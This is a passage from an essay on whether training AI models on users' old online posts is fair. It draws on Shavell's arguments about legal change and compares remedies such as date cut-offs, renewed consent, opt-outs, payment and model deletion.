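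Steven Shavell, Kaplow's colleague at Harvard, gives two reasons for more caution. In *Risk Aversion and the Optimality of Attenuated Legal Change*, he points out that people can rarely insure against a new law, because it tends to affect everyone in an industry at once, so lawmakers should often choose a milder change. In another article, on past behaviour and legal change, he argues that when people have already complied with an old rule, society gains less by making them switch. A factory that has just installed one kind of filter should perhaps keep it until it wears out.

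Applied to AI, this favours exempting existing models from a stricter rule for new ones, because the cost of training the existing models has already been incurred. But Shavell's second argument is about people who complied with the old rules, so a developer must first show that it complied.

### Did nobody expect it?

The users' complaint and much of the sympathy for it depend on the premise that people did not expect training. The surveys give that premise little direct support, because nobody asked people about AI when they wrote their old posts. The state of the technology in 2011 is better evidence, and it makes the premise very secure for the ferry photo. The premise is less secure for the rail-fares comment from January 2023, and false for anything people posted after reading the April 2025 notices.

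An unexpected use can be unfair even if few people resent it. About two-thirds of Gallup's sample opposed the training, so this point is partly hypothetical here, but it affects what a company owes the rest. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking while its owner is away has done wrong, even if the car comes back with a full tank, the owner never finds out and most owners on the street would not mind. Dead users and people who have given up on privacy do not resent the training either, and it would be strange if that made it fair to use their posts.

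An unexpected use of someone's posts is unfair when the person also loses something or is denied a decision that was theirs. Surprise alone is not enough, as the reported welcome for the suicide-prevention service Live for Tomorrow suggests. Resentment is useful evidence of unfairness, because people who object can usually say what they have lost. Two of the complaints that Rowe and colleagues collected on Reddit were as much about a lost decision as about AI. One person had only just learned of a platform's partnership with an AI company, and another had found that privacy settings reverted after each major update.

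### Comparing the remedies

People who object to training on old posts have several different complaints, and no remedy answers all of them.

| Remedy | Complaint it answers best | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off by date of posting | "Nobody could have known when I posted" | People who posted after the date and still object |
| Renewed permission | "Nobody asked me" | People whom the company cannot ask, or does not think to ask |
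| Opt-out | "I mind, even if others do not" | Anyone who missed the notice |
| Payment | "They are making money from my work" | People who would refuse at any price |
| Deletion of the model | "Nobody can take my post back out" | People who rely on the model |

A cut-off that excludes posts made before a certain date is the only remedy that follows directly from the rule that expectations are judged at the time of posting. It protects dead and dormant users without requiring them to act. It also protects people who appear in other users' photos, but only in old ones. A platform could apply a cut-off easily because it knows the date of every post, but applying one to scraped pages would be harder because they often have no reliable date. Developers would resist a cut-off because almost no text from before ChatGPT came from a chatbot, which makes it especially useful to them. The Cologne court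 used a date of June 2024, but it did not bar training on earlier posts.

Asking for permission again lets people decide whether their old posts are used for training. India's data protection law is a strict version of this approach. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the law has a closed list of uses that don't need consent, and it has no general balancing test. A company that wants to train on existing customer data beyond the original consent must therefore ask again, anonymise the data or leave it alone. But the law does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it would protect a photo shared with friends but not the public ferry photo.

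Researchers face the same problem with brain scans. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that developers review the original consent for each older dataset and leave out those whose participants never considered AI training, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a robust justification. It also recommends that, for now, developers who combine datasets apply the strictest terms to all of them. Developers can review consent for a few hundred studies with forms on file, but not for every forum on the web.

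An assembly of ordinary people could decide on behalf of people nobody can contact. In a hypothetical case in *From Clicks to Consensus*, the data protection authority first surveys several thousand people about whether they ever uploaded photos to the platforms. It then picks a mix of members, and later holds another assembly for women and racialised people, whom AI systems have often harmed. Because non-users can take part, this is one of the few proposals that gives someone like the friend on the quay any say. But an assembly can overrule a person who objects, and *Can AI be Consentful?* points out a limit on any kind of permission, which is that even someone who knows about the training cannot foresee the countless things a model may later generate.

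An opt-out suits people with differing wishes, but it has to come before training. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) calls withdrawing consent afterwards "pointless and ineffective" as a way to prevent unwanted results. An opt-out first offered on the day training starts is therefore of very little use. Lawmakers can combine remedies, as Germany did in section 137l, which provides both a right to object and payment for those who stay silent.

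Payment addresses a complaint about profit, so it helps illustrators more than people who post for friends. The Association of American Publishers wants developers to pay for past training as well as future training. If judges find that past training infringed copyright, such payment is an ordinary remedy. But if lawmakers created a new duty to pay for training that was lawful at the time, that duty would be retroactive. Andreessen Horowitz objects that nobody can identify the owners of billions of pieces of text, so most of the money would never reach them. This is largely right for old posts. If a developer set aside a billion euros for ten billion posts, the person who wrote the ferry caption would be owed ten cents, less than the cost of finding and paying them.

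Deleting the model is the only remedy that undoes the training. In 2021 the FTC required this of Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo-storage app Ever about face recognition and had developed models with their pictures. Rightholders have sought the same remedy against much larger models. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) counted more than thirty American lawsuits whose plaintiffs together sought bans on training without consent, billions of dollars and the destruction of existing models. Sag, a law professor, thinks the plaintiffs should not win on arguments that would halt AI training in the United States.

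Destroying a general-purpose model because of one caption would be disproportionate and would take something useful from people who never objected. Destruction is easier to defend where a company lied to obtain the data, as the FTC alleged of Everalbum, or ignored a ban. In other cases lawmakers could leave the existing model alone and require companies to exclude old posts from the next one. Companies replace their models every year or so, and most users move to the new version. This would not work for a model like Llama, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.
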